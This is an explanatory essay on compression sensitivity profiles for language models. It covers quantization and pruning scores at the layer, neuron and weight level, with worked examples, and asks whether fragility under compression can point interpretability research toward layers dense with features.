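# Compression sensitivity profiles as a guide to where interpretability research should look

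## What is the idea, and what does a reader need to know to judge it?

A compression sensitivity profile shows how much a neural network's performance worsens when engineers compress each of its parts separately. Engineers use these profiles to decide which parts of a language model can be stored less precisely and which need protection. One proposal is to also use them in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such models. Researchers would compress each layer, neuron or weight in turn, see where the model breaks, and start their most intensive analysis there. The guess is that a part which represents many things at once has little room for error, so rounding its numbers does more harm.

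Measuring which parts of a model are sensitive to compression is routine. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), a paper on how compressed language models fail, describes earlier analysis in the area as largely a search for fragile components, meaning those whose compression harms the model more than equally hard compression of other parts. There is much less evidence that a component's fragility indicates what it represents. Two posts on the forum LessWrong come close to this idea. *monosemanticity and quantization* suggests comparing compression methods by what they destroy inside the model instead of by benchmark scores. *linear probes tell you where quantization will hurt* works in the opposite direction, using probes (simple classifiers that read a property off a layer's internal state) to decide which layers should keep their precision. A map built once on news text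 preserved 99–100% of full accuracy on three other datasets at an average of 5 bits, while treating all layers equally preserved 16–41%. This is encouraging evidence for some kind of link between representation and fragility, though a probe detects only the information it was trained to find. No published study seems to have tested the whole proposal.

### The parts of a transformer

Current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, often of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as a shared channel: every component reads from it and adds its own output back. Leaving out normalisation, one layer does this:

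$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a rounding error from an early layer stays there and becomes part of the input to later layers unless one of them cancels it. This alone could make some layers sensitive to compression, whatever they represent.

The attention block moves information between positions. Its query and key projections (a projection is a multiplication by a matrix of weights) determine how much each position draws from the others, its value projection supplies the content, and an output projection writes the mixture back to the stream. The MLP block, short for multi-layer perceptron, treats each position separately. The original transformer had two matrices there. Llama 3 and many other recent models have a gated variant with three:

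$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,h)\odot W_{\text{up}}\,h\big)$$

The up and gate projections each expand the vector into a wider space. The SiLU function pushes strongly negative gate values towards zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The model then multiplies the two wide vectors entry by entry, and the down projection reduces the product to the original vector's width.

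*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025), a study of unusual neurons in open models such as Llama 3.1 8B, defines a neuron as one row of a weight matrix and its output as the dot product of the input with that row. This definition is convenient for compressing weights, but interpretability researchers often use a stricter one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) typically reserve the word for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying a nonlinear function to each one separately. The outputs of the gate and up projections meet this stricter definition, but those of the down projection don't, because they go straight into the residual stream, where no operation favours one axis over another.

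### Rounding a row of weights

Quantization means storing weights, or the activations that flow between layers, with fewer bits, which forces each number onto a coarser grid. The simplest method, as *TTQ* (2026) puts it, is round-to-nearest (RTN): each weight moves to the closest grid point and nothing else changes. In the common symmetric version, which von Berg, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization*, set out, the largest weight fixes the step *s* between grid points. With *B* bits,

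$$s = \frac{\max_i |w_i|}{2^{B-1}-1}, \qquad \hat w_i = s\cdot\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w_i}{s}\right)$$

At 4 bits, the grid runs from −7 to 7 steps. For a row of four weights whose largest entry is 0.70, the step is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, and the weights round as follows.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Divided by the step | 7 | −2 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
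| Rounded | 7 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight after RTN | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |

The third weight rounds to zero because the 0.70 in the same row makes the step too large. Without the 0.70, the largest entry would be 0.20, the step would shrink to about 0.029, and the third weight would round to 0.029. One very large weight can therefore cause large rounding errors in the weights that share its step. For this reason, engineers rarely use a single step for a whole layer at low precision. They use a separate step for each row, or for each group of, say, 128 weights. Some versions also shift the grid with a "zero point" so that it covers the row's range from minimum to maximum.

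The size of the errors in the weights is also a poor guide to the size of the error in the output. This neuron's output is now off by 0.04 times its third input plus 0.01 times its fourth. If the third input is usually near zero, its part of the error is negligible. If it is often 50, its part is often 2. More careful methods therefore run a small sample of text, called calibration data, through the model to see what the inputs look like. GPTQ, one of the best known, rounds the weights column by column and adjusts the columns it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far, so a row that looks fragile under RTN may look sturdy under GPTQ.

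Pruning sets weights to zero, and sparsity is the share of weights that are zero. The simplest rule removes the weights smallest in magnitude first, so at 50% sparsity the row above becomes 0.70, −0.20, 0, 0. Pruning a whole neuron zeroes its whole row. The two kinds of compression overlap because rounding can also set weights to zero, as RTN did with the third weight above.

Most studies of language models measure the harm from compression by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to the actual next token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, and an entry in a sensitivity profile is often just the rise in perplexity after one part of the model is compressed.

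The size of that rise depends heavily on the number of bits. When von Berg and colleagues ran GPTQ on five language models, the rule for choosing the step changed perplexity substantially at 2–3 bits but hardly at all at 6 bits or more. A profile made at 8 bits may therefore show too little damage to rank the parts, while the ranking in one made at 2 bits may partly reflect how the step was chosen.

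### Features, neurons and density

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in Korean". Researchers usually take it to be a direction in activation space, the space of all the vectors a layer can produce. There is no agreed formal definition, which also makes features hard to count. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions without firmly committing to any, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions were still elusive.

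Most neurons don't stand for a single feature. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. Barez and colleagues add a causal condition, that changing the neuron's activation must shift the model's behaviour on each of those features. Polysemantic neurons are common. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, in which the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons.

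The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. This works when few features are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network that represented five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Its feature density, the number of features per dimension, is 2.5.

In a real model nobody knows the features in advance, and the usual tool for finding them is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activation vector *h* into a much longer list *z* of non-negative numbers, one per dictionary entry; a decoder adds up the corresponding directions to rebuild the vector as *ĥ*. Training minimises

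$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i z_i$$

where the first term rewards accuracy and the second pushes most of the *z* to zero. Bricken and colleagues focused on a dictionary that split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, many of them far easier to label than the neurons were.

The researchers chose the dictionary size of 4,096, so the resulting ratio of eight does not measure the layer's density. They also trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on the same layer. Some entries may also be inactive. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of about 34 million entries on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and roughly 65% of them never fired over a sample of ten million tokens. A density figure therefore needs a rule for which entries to count and how much weight to give each. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira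 and colleagues (2025) weight each entry by its share of the total activation and report "effective features" per neuron.

A neuron's polysemanticity is different from a layer's feature density, and confusing the two, as people often do, would be a serious mistake for this proposal. For example, a layer might have two neurons and two features whose directions lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic, but the layer's feature density is one feature per neuron and there is no superposition.

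Bricken and colleagues give a case where training would favour such mixing. A single on-off neuron must help predict the next token for four mutually exclusive features, each with its own correct token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, because partial information about every feature reduces the average loss more than exact information about one.

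Inferring polysemanticity from feature density is safer than the reverse, but coarse. As Bereska and colleagues note, a layer with more features than neurons must have some polysemantic neurons, but density alone doesn't show which ones. The residual stream can also be dense with features, yet it has no neurons in the strict sense, so the inference doesn't apply there. A profile over neurons can therefore be checked against polysemanticity and a profile over layers against density, but success with one would be weak evidence about the other.

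### Three claims

The proposal bundles three claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

1. Researchers can measure fragility stably, so that the ranking of parts survives reasonable changes in method, data and number of bits.
2. Fragility tracks polysemanticity or feature density.
3. Parts with many features are the best place to spend analysis.

Sensitivity profiles can differ between models. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *VLAQuantBench*, used RTN to round both weights and activations to 4 bits in four models that control robot arms. In π0.5, compressing only the language backbone cut task success from 99% to zero, while compressing only the action head, the part that produces movements, left it at 70.5%. The order was reversed in X-VLA, where task success was 96.3% with the backbone compressed and zero with the action head compressed.

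A profile built by compressing one part at a time also misses damage that arises from compressing parts together. Within π0.5's action head, compressing the attention layers lowered performance by 1 percentage point and compressing a set of normalisation layers lowered it by 5.5, but compressing both lowered it by 97.5. These collapses disappeared when activations were at 8 bits or uncompressed. Robot control is probably a harsh test, since each clumsy movement changes what the robot sees next, and language models scored by perplexity may well show less damage.

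A perfectly stable profile might also measure something other than features. A third robot model in the same study, OpenVLA-OFT, fell from 92.5% to 8% success on a set of long tasks when its weights were reduced to 3 bits. Xu and colleagues restored it to near its original level by protecting a single output projection of 28,672 weights and leaving the other 441 layers at 3 bits. The projection's size, 7 × 4,096, fits a layer that turns a wide internal vector into the seven numbers of an arm command. It is the last step before the arm moves, so no later layer can compensate for its errors. Its position seems enough to explain its fragility without assuming crowded features, just as the outsized weight alone explained the lost 0.04 in the worked row.

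Which layer is most useful to study also depends on what researchers are looking for. Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because training there took less compute and partly because they expected the middle layer to hold interesting, abstract features. They found some related to deception and sycophancy. For someone who wants to study those, a layer with fewer features that includes them is more useful than a layer with many features for spelling patterns. Sharkey and colleagues also point to some work suggesting that representations spread across several layers. If so, ranking layers individually would split up a representation before anyone had studied it.

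## How is the fragility of a layer measured, and do the measures agree?

The most direct way to measure a layer's fragility is to compress only that layer and see how much the model's output changes. In *MXSens*, Harma, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) run the original model on 128 samples of web text and store its final output. They then round one layer to 4 bits, run the same text again and record the squared distance between the two outputs. They repeat this for every layer and divide the scores by the largest, which gives a profile from 0 to 1.

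In this literature, "layer" can mean a whole block (attention plus MLP) or one of the weight matrices inside it. *FAMPWQ* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts 224 layers in Llama-3-8B, which has 32 blocks with seven matrices each. Profiling every matrix at one bit-width takes 225 runs over the calibration text, including one run of the original model. Profiling every matrix at three bit-widths takes 673 runs, and profiling by block at one bit-width takes 33. This is practical for a model of that size, but testing every pair of matrices would take 24,976 runs, and there are more than 10¹⁰⁶ ways to assign three bit-widths to 224 matrices.

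Studies also differ in the final outcome they measure. *From Attention Sensitivity to Layer Role* (HosseinpourFardi, Alihadi and colleagues, 2026), which compares scores on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, measures how far the model's next-token probabilities move. Other studies use the rise in loss (the logarithm of perplexity). Squared distance counts every change in the output, including those that leave the prediction no worse, so it can rank layers differently from loss even when everything else is the same.

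### Estimating the damage from curvature

Engineers often want scores without hundreds of runs, and most of the cheaper scores come from a Taylor expansion. If rounding moves a layer's weights *w* by a small amount δ, then

$$L(w+\delta)-L(w)\;\approx\; g^\top\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where *g* is the gradient of the loss and *H* is the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives. Training stops near a point where the gradient is close to zero, so most methods drop the first term and keep ½ δᵀHδ. A layer is fragile, on this account, if the loss curves steeply in the directions in which rounding pushes its weights.

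Nobody can write down *H* for a real layer. Mistral's query projection has 16.8 million weights, so its Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. The usual way out is to treat the rounding errors as random. On a grid with step *s*, an error falls anywhere between −*s*/2 and *s*/2 with roughly equal probability, which gives it a mean of zero and a variance of *s*²/12. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use the same approximation. If the errors of different weights are also independent, the terms that pair one weight with another average out to zero, and only the diagonal of the Hessian remains:

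$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta L]\;\approx\;\tfrac12\cdot\frac{s^2}{12}\sum_i H_{ii}\;=\;\frac{s^2}{24}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

The sum of the diagonal entries is the trace. HAWQ-V2, a method from 2020, made the average trace a standard measure of a layer's sensitivity. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues multiply the trace by the squared rounding error that actually occurs at *b* bits:

$$\Omega_i(b)=\mathrm{Tr}(H_i)\,\lVert Q_b(W_i)-W_i\rVert^2$$

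Here *W*ᵢ is the layer's weight matrix and *Q*_b(*W*ᵢ) is the same matrix after rounding. They use the full trace, whereas HAWQ-V2 used the average, but this difference doesn't affect the ranking if the layers are equal in size.

Hutchinson's method estimates the trace without building the Hessian. It draws a vector *v* whose entries are +1 or −1 at random and computes *v*ᵀ*Hv*, whose average over many draws equals the trace. Take a layer with two weights and the Hessian

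$$H=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

whose trace is 6. The vector (1, 1) gives 4 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 8, the vector (1, −1) gives 4 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 4, and their average is 6. Software can compute the product *Hv* with two backward passes through the network, so each draw is cheap. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues use ten draws per layer.

The Fisher shortcut avoids second derivatives and needs only one backward pass per example. For a model that predicts probabilities, the average of the squared gradients approximates the diagonal of the Hessian if the model's predictions fit the data well. Lee and colleagues adapt this by computing the squared gradients before and after rounding a layer and scoring the layer by their relative change. Because they divide by the original value, a layer whose squared gradients were tiny before rounding can score high even if rounding it barely affects the loss.

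There is some evidence, though limited, that the trace score can replace the direct test on GPT-2's attention layers. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues used each method to decide which layers should get more bits. At the four budgets from 3.5 bits upwards, the resulting perplexities differed by only 0.17 on average, although the direct test needed about 73 model loads. However, that average includes a budget of exactly 4 bits, where both methods gave every layer 4 bits and the results had to match. The two methods could also rank layers differently and still produce similar perplexities, especially at budgets where no allocation does much harm.

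The two methods diverged at an average of 3 bits. The trace score led to a perplexity of 86.4 and the direct test to 45.4, while giving every layer 3 bits led to 38.4. The gap between the two methods was wider in the MLP layers, where perplexity was 120.7 with the trace score, 46.2 with the direct test and 53.7 with equal bits. The direct test detected useful structure in the MLP layers that the trace score did not.

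### From 4 bits to 3

The second-order estimate also predicts how fast damage grows as the number of bits falls. On a symmetric grid, the largest weight lies 7 steps from zero at 4 bits and 3 steps at 3 bits. The step therefore widens by a factor of 7/3, and the predicted damage grows by a factor of (7/3)², about 5.4. If the largest weight is 0.70, the step widens from 0.1 to 0.233. With the two-weight Hessian above, the predicted rise in loss grows from 0.0025 to 0.0136. A grid with a zero point has 15 steps at 4 bits and 7 at 3 bits, so its predicted damage grows by a factor of about 4.6.

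HosseinpourFardi and colleagues found that Ω grew roughly fivefold between 4 and 3 bits in both GPT-2 and Mistral, almost regardless of the layer. This matches the prediction, but the trace in the formula is the same at both bit-widths, so all the growth comes from the squared rounding error. The match therefore shows that rounding errors behave much like random noise of the expected size, but not that the loss responds to them as the formula implies.

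The noise model starts to fail at 2 bits. Going from 3 bits to 2 should multiply the damage by 9, but Ω grew only five- to sevenfold. A symmetric 2-bit grid has three values, so many weights round to zero, and the error in each of those weights can't exceed the weight's own size.

The perplexities in the same study allow a check on the loss itself, although only with all the layers of a given kind rounded together. Taking logarithms gives these rises in loss over the original model:

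| Matrices rounded | Rise at 4 bits | Rise at 3 bits | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, query, key and value | 0.074 | 0.454 | 6× |
| GPT-2, MLP | 0.074 | 0.791 | 11× |
| Mistral, all seven per block | 0.043 | 0.380 | 9× |
| Mistral, query, key and value | 0.008 | 0.595 | 78× |

The last row is suspicious because rounding three matrices per block to 3 bits seems to have done more harm than rounding all seven. The runs had different baselines, so they aren't strictly comparable. The attention-only run also solved GPTQ's equations at a lower numerical precision, which HosseinpourFardi and colleagues warn can distort perplexity. Even without that row, the loss grew by more than the predicted factor of 5.4 every time. The formula assumes small rounding errors, and at 3 bits they are probably too large.

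The choice of grid also affects the scores. Helcig and colleagues give the example of weights that run from −0.8 to 1.2. A symmetric grid has to cover −1.2 to 1.2, so its steps are 1.2 times as wide as those of a grid fitted to the weights, and its error variance is 1.44 times as large. A layer with lopsided weights can therefore look 44% more fragile on one grid than on another.

### Layers that do more damage together

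*ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reverses the procedure to take the other layers' errors into account. It rounds every layer to 3 bits, restores one to full precision and records how much the loss falls. If the damage from each layer simply added up, both procedures would give the same profile.

A layer's fragility can be measured by compressing it alone or by restoring it while other layers stay compressed, and the two measures can disagree about how much more fragile one layer is than another. In the action head of the robot model π0.5, compressing only the attention layers lowered task success by 1 point, compressing only the normalisation layers lowered it by 5.5, and compressing both lowered it by 97.5. With both compressed, restoring the attention layers would therefore recover 92 points and restoring the normalisation layers 96.5. Both measures rank the normalisation layers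 as more fragile, but the difference is more than fivefold by the first and only about 5% by the second.

In Gemma2-9B, Li and colleagues compared several scores that take little compute with the results of restoring one block at a time. None of the three scores computed on the full-precision model, based on gradients, Fisher information and the layers' inputs, recovered the ranking. A gradient computed on the already quantized model ranked the blocks correctly but overstated the size of the effects. Quantization moves the weights away from the point where the gradient is near zero, so the first-order term of the Taylor expansion, which most methods drop, becomes larger than the second-order term.

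Engineers have to compress the whole model, so this is a strong reason for them to compute scores during compression. Interpretability researchers usually study the original model, so compressing one layer at a time is the more natural test for them. Still, the Gemma2-9B result counts against treating fragility as a fixed property of a layer, because how much a layer's precision matters depends on the state of the other layers.

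Shapley scoring, which comes from game theory, is a compromise between the two procedures. It scores each layer by the damage it adds when layers are compressed one after another, averaged over all possible orders. In π0.5, the attention layers add 1 point of damage if they are compressed before the normalisation layers and 92 if they are compressed after them, so their Shapley score is 46.5. The normalisation layers add 5.5 if they go first and 96.5 if they go second, so their score is 51. Together, the two scores account for all 97.5 points of damage from compressing both parts.

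The price is more runs. An exact calculation for 224 matrices would need all 2²²⁴ combinations, so researchers sample random orders instead, and even 100 orders would take about 22,400 runs. Helcig and colleagues reduce the number by scoring groups of matrices that must share a bit-width. They contrast this with a cheaper linear estimate,

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\sum_m \alpha_m e_m$$

where Δ_KL is the change in the model's output probabilities, *e*ₘ is the relative rounding error within group *m*, and αₘ is the harm per unit of that error. Researchers find αₘ by adding random noise to the group. The estimate is fast but assumes that groups don't interact, so it would miss the collapse in π0.5 entirely.

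### Scores from the weights alone

Some scores need no text and no runs at all. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outliers*, combine two properties of a block's weight matrices. One is excess kurtosis, which is high when a few weights are far larger than the rest:

$$\kappa=\frac{\mathbb{E}[(w-\mu)^4]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[(w-\mu)^2]\big)^2}-3$$

where μ is the mean weight. Because outliers widen the step, high kurtosis should mean larger rounding errors.

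The other property comes from the matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Zhang and colleagues multiply the sum of these values by the exponential of their entropy, which is high when a matrix uses many directions about equally. They also give more weight to directions that respond to specific patterns or strongly affect the predicted word. Of all the scores here, this one is most like a measure of how much a layer represents. But it can't count features in superposition, because a matrix has no more singular directions than dimensions.

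Zhang and colleagues tested such scores by giving the higher-ranked half of the blocks 4 bits and the rest 2 bits. On Llama-3.1-8B, whose original perplexity was 6.24, their score led to a perplexity of 7.25, compared with 7.74 for a score based on kurtosis and 9.22 for one based on the plain size of the rounding error. Their score also did best on Qwen2.5-7B, with 8.61, but the order of the others changed. The kurtosis score did better than ZD, another outlier-based score, on Llama (7.74 versus 8.42) but worse on Qwen (9.84 versus 9.23). The test checks only whether a score puts the right blocks in the top half, so a good result doesn't establish that the full ranking is right.

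### The profiles disagree

The published profiles differ, as expected given their different measures, but the size of the disagreement matters to anyone who wants to use a profile to choose which layers to study.

| Model and part | Study | Damage measured at | Most fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, attention | HosseinpourFardi and colleagues | The block's own attention | Block 3 of 12 |
| GPT-2, MLP | HosseinpourFardi and colleagues | The block's own MLP output | Last block |
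| Mistral-7B-v0.1, attention | HosseinpourFardi and colleagues | The block's own attention | Final blocks |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Harma and colleagues | The model's final output | Early layers |
| Llama-3-8B | Harma and colleagues | The model's final output | Early layers |
| Llama-3-8B | Li and colleagues | The loss, with all layers at 3 bits | Second and last blocks |
| Qwen1.5-7B | Harma and colleagues | The model's final output | Middle layers |

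The highest trace among attention layers was 41 times the lowest in GPT-2 and 135 times the lowest in Mistral. Each lost bit multiplies the predicted damage by roughly four to five, so GPT-2's spread is equivalent to losing between two and three bits of precision, and Mistral's to losing about three. Among GPT-2's MLP layers, the highest trace was only about 4.5 times the lowest. The choice of layers also changes which GPT-2 block looks most fragile, since researchers would pick out an early block if they scored only the attention layers and the last block if they scored only the MLP layers.

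A score can be very stable across different texts. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues computed GPT-2's attention traces on Wikipedia articles and again on web pages. The two sets correlated at 0.9995, and only one pair of neighbouring blocks, less than 1% apart, swapped ranks. So disagreement seems to depend far more on the choice of measure and the part of the model than on the choice of calibration data.

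The two Mistral profiles run in opposite directions. The studies used different versions of the model, and the results don't rule out some effect from that. They also covered different components, since HosseinpourFardi and colleagues scored only the query, key and value projections, but this is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Harma and colleagues found the early peak in every type of linear layer, including those three. When HosseinpourFardi and colleagues extended their score to all seven matrices in Mistral, the rise with depth became even steeper, at 381-fold.

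That leaves the error measure as the most likely cause. The trace score for Mistral measures how strongly rounding disturbs the attention inside the same block, while Harma and colleagues measure the disturbance at the end of the model. Activations tend to grow with depth, so errors of the same relative size become larger in absolute terms. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues suspect that their score partly reflects this growth. But dividing each trace by the average size of its layer's inputs didn't solve the problem; it raised Mistral's perplexity at 4.5 bits from 7.25 to 10.77.

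One experiment in the same study shows that a local measure can be badly misleading. HosseinpourFardi and colleagues compressed Mistral to an average of 4.3 bits, then adjusted the rounded weights of block 0 to reproduce that block's attention more accurately. The local error fell by a factor of 4.6, but the whole model's perplexity rose from 7.4 to 239.5. The bit-widths did not change, so how fragile block 0 looks can depend on how its weights are rounded as well as on the number of bits.

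The measures disagree less on Llama-3-8B. Both studies find fragility near the start, but only Li and colleagues also find it in the last block. They measured loss in a model already quantized to 3 bits, whereas Harma and colleagues measured output distance in an otherwise intact model. Either difference could explain the second peak.

A matrix's role may be a better way to organise a profile than its depth. In every block of GPT-2, the direct test led to extra bits for the MLP matrix that expands the vector and fewer for the one that reduces it. For Mistral, HosseinpourFardi and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule that depends only on a matrix's role and needs no measurement. With no matrix allowed below 3 bits, the rule did better than the trace score at an average of 4.5 bits, with a perplexity of 6.93 against 7.16, but worse at 3.5 bits, with 7.88 against 7.51.

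Findings also differ on which matrix roles are fragile. Lee and colleagues report that value projections and down projections are orders of magnitude more sensitive than other matrices, but the down projection is the matrix that got fewer bits in GPT-2. In Mistral, giving 2 bits to 30 of the 32 down projections raised perplexity to 32.3, which fits Lee and colleagues' view better. Anyone looking for crowded features would have to compare matrices with the same role, because otherwise the profile may mostly reflect differences between roles.

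### How position creates fragility

An early layer can be fragile simply because its errors pass through all the later blocks. For a small error εᵢ that enters the residual stream at block *i*,

$$\varepsilon_{\text{final}}\approx(I+J_N)\cdots(I+J_{i+2})(I+J_{i+1})\,\varepsilon_i$$

where *N* is the number of blocks, *I* stands for the residual stream carrying the error forward unchanged, and *J*ₖ describes how block *k*'s output responds to a change in its input. Suppose that each block enlarges the error by 5%. Over 31 blocks it grows 4.5-fold, and its square grows about 21-fold. The first and last blocks of a 32-block model could then have identical rounding errors and still differ 21-fold in a profile of squared output error, whatever features they represent.

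Harma and colleagues say the early peaks in Llama and Mistral arise because early errors compound, while late ones stay more localised. An experiment on GPT-2 by HosseinpourFardi and colleagues offers some support. Multiplying each block's trace score by the number of blocks from there to the end cut perplexity from 86.4 to 43.9 when they compressed the attention layers to an average of 3 bits, and from 40.1 to 29.9 when they compressed the MLP layers to an average of 3.5. They argue that the correction can't be a general rule, because in Mistral it would penalise the blocks with the highest scores. But those scores are local and leave out amplification, so a high score in a late block doesn't show that the correction is wrong.

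Fragility peaks in the middle of Qwen1.5-7B and in the last block of Llama-3-8B, so the amplification of errors from block to block can't be the whole explanation. If it were, fragility would fall steadily with depth in every model. Something about those layers must make their rounding errors larger or more harmful. The linear estimate that Helcig and colleagues describe measures these separately: *e*ₘ is the size of a layer's own error, and αₘ is the harm that an error of a given size does there. A researcher using fragility as a clue to features could start by checking which of the two makes a layer stand out, because a high *e*ₘ may just reflect a few outsized weights and a high αₘ may just reflect the layer's position.

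### Removing a layer altogether

Li and colleagues' formulation treats removal as compression to zero bits. If a whole block is removed, the residual stream still carries its input to the next block, so the model loses only what the removed block would have added.

Removing a block, however, tests how much the model needs its contribution, while rounding tests how exact that contribution has to be. A block that adds roughly the same large vector at every position could be essential and still be easy to round. The second-order estimate is also of little use for removal, because δ is then as large as the weights themselves. Li and colleagues start their search for the best bit-widths well above zero for a related reason. When most of a model is at 1 bit or removed, its activations collapse and the gradients become unreliable.

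Block 0 of Mistral shows how much the two tests can disagree. Before the harmful adjustment, six of its seven matrices were at 2 bits, and its weights were so far from the originals that setting them all to zero would have produced a slightly smaller error. Yet the whole model had a perplexity of 7.4, compared with 6.6 for the original, so GPTQ's rounding had apparently preserved much of what the block does.

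A score called LIM rates a block by how much its output differs from its input, which is roughly a measure of what the model would lose without that block. It therefore provides indirect evidence about whether removal would rank layers as quantization does. Zhang and colleagues compared LIM with their own score and three others that use calibration data. Of the five, LIM gave the highest average accuracy when used to compress Llama-3.1-8B, but the lowest on Qwen2.5-7B. Whether the blocks that change the residual stream most are good candidates for extra precision thus depends on the model.

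## How is the fragility of single neurons and weights measured, and what causes it?

Llama-3-8B's transformer blocks contain 224 weight matrices, 458,752 MLP neurons, and about seven billion weights. Testing the neurons one at a time would take about 2,000 times as many runs as testing the matrices, and testing every weight is infeasible. Pruning and quantization methods therefore score weights with formulas that need little or no calibration text.

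### Scoring a weight

Magnitude pruning scores a weight by its absolute size. This works if all the inputs are about equally large, but in large language models they aren't. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, therefore multiply the weight's size by the norm of its input:

$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here *X*ⱼ is the list of values that input *j* takes over all the calibration tokens, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. The method is called Wanda, for "weights and activations". In the row of four weights from the rounding example, suppose the third input's norm is 50 times as large as each of the others.

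| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Input norm | 1 | 1 | 50 | 1 |
| Magnitude score | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Wanda score | 0.70 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.11 |

The third weight has the smallest magnitude but the highest Wanda score. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning would zero the third and fourth weights, whose Wanda scores total 2.11. Wanda would zero the second and fourth, whose scores total 0.31.

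SparseGPT, another pruning method from 2023, also allows for the fact that the remaining weights can make up for a lost one. Its score is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}}$$

where *X*ᵀ*X* is, up to a constant, the Hessian of the squared error in the matrix's own output, and λ is a small number that keeps the inversion stable. If the inputs are uncorrelated and λ is zero, the score is just the square of Wanda's and ranks the weights in a row identically. Correlated inputs change the picture. Suppose that two inputs have a norm of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and that one of them has a weight of 1. Removing that weight causes a squared error of 1 if nothing else changes, but only 0.19 if the other weight rises by 0.9 to compensate, and 0.19 is the SparseGPT score. A weight can therefore look sturdy because its neighbour is able to do its job.

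When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B, perplexity rose from 5.68 to 17.29 with magnitude pruning, 7.26 with Wanda and 7.22 with SparseGPT. With a single calibration sequence, Wanda's perplexity was still only 7.66. Wanda and SparseGPT both score weights locally, by the disturbance at the output of one matrix, and a local measure was badly misleading for block 0 of Mistral. Later pruning scores try to correct this with gradients, which *Wanda++* (2025) computes over a region of the model.

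AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) scores whole input channels. Each channel is a column of the matrix, containing all the weights that multiply one input. AWQ picks out the salient channels by the size of their activations and searches for a scaling factor for each one (Yu, Wang and colleagues, *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, 2024). In the row above, multiplying the third weight by 10 turns 0.04 into 0.4, which is exactly four steps of 0.1, so rounding to 4 bits doesn't change it. Dividing the third input by 10 keeps the neuron's output the same.

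This choice of channels does not help rank the neurons of a matrix, because every neuron (row) receives the same inputs, including the channels with large activations.

### From weight scores to a neuron score

The obvious way to score a neuron is to add up the scores of its weights. With Wanda, the row above gets 0.70 + 0.20 + 2.00 + 0.11 = 3.01, and its smallest weight contributes about two thirds of that.

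Such a sum can differ greatly from the harm done by ablating the neuron, which means fixing its output at zero. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1 and −1 on two inputs that are always equal. Its summed score is twice the norm of either input, but its output is always zero, so ablating it changes nothing. The sum also leaves out what the rest of the model does with the output. A gate neuron may feed a huge weight in the down projection despite a modest score, or only tiny weights despite a high one.

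Experiments suggest that these scores are not comparable across neurons. Wanda normally removes the same share of weights from each row. Sun, Liu and colleagues also tried ranking all the weights in a layer together, so that more could be removed from neurons with low scores. If the scores meant the same thing in every row, this should have helped, but perplexity rose from 7.26 to 7.95. Magnitude pruning also did worse this way, with perplexity rising from 13.41 to 17.29. Image classifiers showed no similar trend. In language models, at least, a Wanda score seems to be a reasonable guide to which of a neuron's weights matter, but a poorer guide to which neurons matter.

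### Outlier weights and outlier channels

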